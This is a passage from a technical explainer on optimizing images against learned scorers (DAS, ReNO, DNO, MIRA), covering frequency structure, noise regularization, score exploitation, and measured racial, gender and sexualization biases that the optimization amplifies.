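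The components favour coarse structure. In a simplified case with only P₂₂₄ and P₅₆, each value in P₅₆ controls a block of 4 × 4 pixels. If the score gradient is 0.01 at every pixel in a block, the gradient is 0.01 for each fine value and 0.16 for the coarse value, which sums over 16 pixels. One step then changes each pixel in proportion to 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. If the gradient instead alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 in a checkerboard pattern, the coarse value's gradient is zero and each pixel changes in proportion to 0.01. The uniform change grows 17 times as fast, although a change of the same size raises the score equally in both cases.

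DAS changes which solutions the optimizer reaches first, but it does not rule out any image, because P₂₂₄ alone can produce any picture, including adversarial patterns. Fine patterns might therefore return in a much longer run. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method works so well.

They also point out that DAS images have a frequency spectrum like that of photographs. In both, the power of a pattern falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of times the pattern repeats across the image, so patterns twice as fine have about a quarter of the power.

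A rough calculation suggests that the components produce this spectrum almost automatically. A pattern of frequency f fits only into components with at least about 2f pixels per side, and each component multiplies the step by (224/r)². Adding up the components that can hold the pattern gives a total proportional to

Σ 1/r², for r from 2f to 224

which is about 1/(2f) unless f is close to its maximum of 112. The size of the change thus falls as 1/f and its power as 1/f². Even a gradient of pure random noise would give the first step a natural spectrum. The spectrum confirms that DAS holds back fine detail, but says little about whether the picture means anything.

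### Ablations and written words

In one of Fort and Whitaker's examples, optimizing pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and also adding the components gave a recognizable image. They report that neither the altered copies nor the components are enough alone. Using three CLIP models instead of one helped only marginally, and one was enough, although some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

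Visible shortcuts remained, such as spelling out the prompt in the image. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted 0.3 or 0.6 times the image's similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" from its score. They also discouraged "multiple exposure", because the images tended to contain several overlapping pictures, and sometimes added terms such as "volumetric lighting" for a more polished look. Some of the pictures' quality therefore comes from these corrections.

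The evidence for DAS consists of example images, but a later paper measured how recognizable its images are. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They optimized each image until Gemma's representation of it in a chosen layer resembled that of a word, such as "Jupiter". They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, what the image showed.

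When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons (guessing would get 25%) and about half of the activities made from the first layer, but almost no famous people or nationalities. Without the hint, it reliably recognized only animals, at about 45%. Recognition also fell to almost nothing in Gemma's middle layers, but not in those of another model, InternVL 3.

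Many of the images again contained written words. Wybitul and colleagues caution that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 identified. Suppressing fine patterns can therefore produce images that transfer to another network but are unclear to people.

### Whether recognizable images require robust training

DAS shows that getting recognizable pictures out of CLIP does not require robust training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe reconstructing images from their vectors by direct optimization as a benefit of robust vision models, but Fort and Whitaker did it with ordinary CLIP. They recovered the main subject, layout and style of several pictures from vectors of only 512 numbers.

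But DAS does not make the scorer more robust. A different optimizer can still find a meaningless pattern that scores highly. The components also do not directly apply to reward fine-tuning, which changes a generator's weights. Robust CLIP models also work with a much cruder search, as in Croce and colleagues' grey-image experiment.

The two approaches may also work better together, since CLIPAG improved CLIPDraw's drawings even when CLIPDraw already used random views. A direct test would be to run DAS with ordinary and robust versions of the same CLIP model and ask people to judge the images.

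### Optimizing only the starting noise

ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization) uses a generator G that turns random noise ε and a prompt into an image in a single step. The generator's weights stay fixed, and the optimizer looks for better noise:

maximize over ε: K(ε) + Σ λᵢ · scoreᵢ( G(ε, prompt) )

The scorers are HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP similarity, with weights λᵢ that give ImageReward the most influence. ReNO follows the gradient for 50 steps, limits the length of each gradient, and keeps the highest-scoring image it finds. The gradient passes through only one generator step, so it doesn't explode as it did in DRaFT with long sampling chains. An earlier method, DOODL, took 20 minutes to optimize the noise of a 50-step generator, while ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds.

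The term K keeps the length of the noise plausible. If ε consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the probability density of its length ‖ε‖ is proportional to ‖ε‖^(d−1) · exp(−‖ε‖²/2). K is the logarithm of this expression:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

For random noise ε made of d numbers, the most likely length ‖ε‖ is √(d − 1). The generator FLUX starts from 65,536 numbers, so the most likely length is 256, and the actual length almost never differs from that by more than 2 or 3. Rewarding the probability density of ε itself, rather than of its length, would not work, because that density is highest when every number is zero, which looks nothing like random noise.

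One demonstration used a toy score that rewards blue and penalizes red and green. An optimizer that controlled the pixels would produce a solid blue square. ReNO made the car in the picture blue and then began to change the background, but the image still showed a car.

### Gains from ReNO

Eyring and colleagues first tested each scorer separately on the generator SD-Turbo. The table shows how well the objects' colours matched the prompts on T2I-CompBench, and the images' average score from the LAION aesthetic predictor.

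| Scorer used by ReNO | Colours | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.647 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.663 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.644 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 5.704 |

CLIP similarity and ImageReward improved the colours but lowered the aesthetic score somewhat, while the combination improved both. The colour test may overstate ImageReward's gains, since both are built on BLIP. On GenEval, which uses an unrelated object detector, the combination raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.49 to 0.62 and FLUX-schnell's from 0.64 to 0.72, above the slower FLUX-dev's 0.68.

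People also preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77% of comparisons, and to SDXL with 50 sampling steps in more than 60%. Eyring and colleagues then left each scorer out of the optimization in turn. With SD-Turbo, the omitted score still rose for 80% to 95% of images. This is encouraging, although HPSv2.1 and PickScore are closely related, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

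Unlike reward fine-tuning, ReNO did not reduce the variety of images. The average DINO similarity between SD-Turbo's images for the same prompt fell from 0.770 to 0.712. ReNO optimizes each image separately from its own random start and stops early, so different starts can lead to different pictures.

When Eyring and colleagues briefly tried the LAION aesthetic predictor as the objective, the scores rose but the images did not always look better. They suspect this predictor is easier to exploit because its score does not depend on the prompt.

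### Plausible noise and plausible images

K depends only on the length of the noise. If all 65,536 numbers equal 1, the length is exactly 256, but the noise contains no randomness. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) report in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* that ReNO's optimized noise often drifts away from a normal distribution and that the images get worse. Their stricter term also compares the noise's higher moments and frequency spectrum with those of random noise. It outperformed earlier terms in their tests on aesthetics and text matching.

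In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that no limit on the noise is enough, because two very similar noises can give very different images. They tested Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which has much more freedom than ReNO because it adjusts the noise added at every sampling step as well as the starting noise. With the aesthetic predictor as the objective, DNO turned a picture of a fly into a high-scoring image without a fly. When the score rewarded darkness, DNO made almost entirely black images that left out the white cat in the prompt.

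Their own method adds a penalty, similar to a KL penalty, for moving away from the images that the original noise would produce. In a human study, its images won 80.3% of comparisons with DNO's. The scorer rated its images lower than DNO's, as one would expect if some of DNO's gain came from exploiting the scorer.

### Changes in apparent race and sexualized images

Even a realistic image can score well because of a scorer's bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ReNO on three one-step generators with one scorer at a time. They used 100 steps, twice as many as Eyring and colleagues. As a control, they optimized a simple formula that measures the amount of fine detail in an image and involves no training data.

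The first experiment used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women of six ethnic groups in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. An automatic classifier flagged sexual content before and after optimization, and another program measured the share of exposed skin. Optimizing against PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, the optimization removed clothes or introduced sexualized poses, although the original image already matched the prompt.

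The second experiment used neutral prompts, such as a request for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender. Then they ran ReNO and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. Their classifier compared each image's CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

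The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled White after optimization, grouped by their label before optimization. The averages weight the three groups equally. For the last column, Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the optimization to lower the score.

| Scorer | Asian before | Black before | Latino before | Average | Average, score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 25.4 |
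| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 30.4 |
| CLIP similarity | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 13.9 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 19.9 | 27.4 |
| Control | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 19.6 | 10.5 |

The control matters because the starting noise came from a special search, and any disturbance might return the generator to its usual output. About 20% of images turned White under the control, so such disturbance probably explains part of the shift, but HPSv2 and ImageReward turned far more images White. Lowering their scores instead of raising them removed most of the effect. PickScore, the worst scorer for sexualized images, differed little from the control here. The aesthetic predictor changed 36% of the White images to another label. Apparent gender also changed, and with ImageReward more than 39% of images of women became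 images of men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found evidence of the same bias by directly scoring sets of matched images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupation prompts, the scorers tended to give higher scores to images of whichever gender is more common in that job in the United States.

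The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the shift. The race classifier is a CLIP model and may share errors with the scorers, and assigning race to an invented person is imprecise, as Abdel Magid and colleagues stress. Optimizing against one scorer for 100 steps is also more aggressive than what Eyring and colleagues recommend. But their mixture of scorers gives the most weight to ImageReward and includes HPSv2.1, an updated version of the scorer with the strongest shift, so mixing these scorers is unlikely to cancel the bias.

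### Which failures each restriction blocks

DAS and ReNO both make meaningless patterns harder to reach. DAS slows their growth, while ReNO is limited to patterns that its generator can draw. The generator also keeps ReNO's images fairly realistic as long as the noise stays plausible. DAS has no generator, so its pictures can contain overlapping subjects or stray letters.

Neither method prevents a visible shortcut that looks natural. An image of a White doctor is as realistic as one of a Black doctor, and changing one into the other requires no fine pattern. The same limit applies to the prompt. In the shark example from the section on DRaFT, the starting noises that lead to a meadow would be as plausible as the rest, and K, unlike a KL penalty, does not penalize moving towards them.

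Blocking these changes requires a score or penalty that measures them. Eyring and colleagues suggest adding safety and fairness objectives to ReNO. A developer could, for instance, penalize changes in a person's apparent race or in skin exposure, but this works only for biases someone has already noticed.
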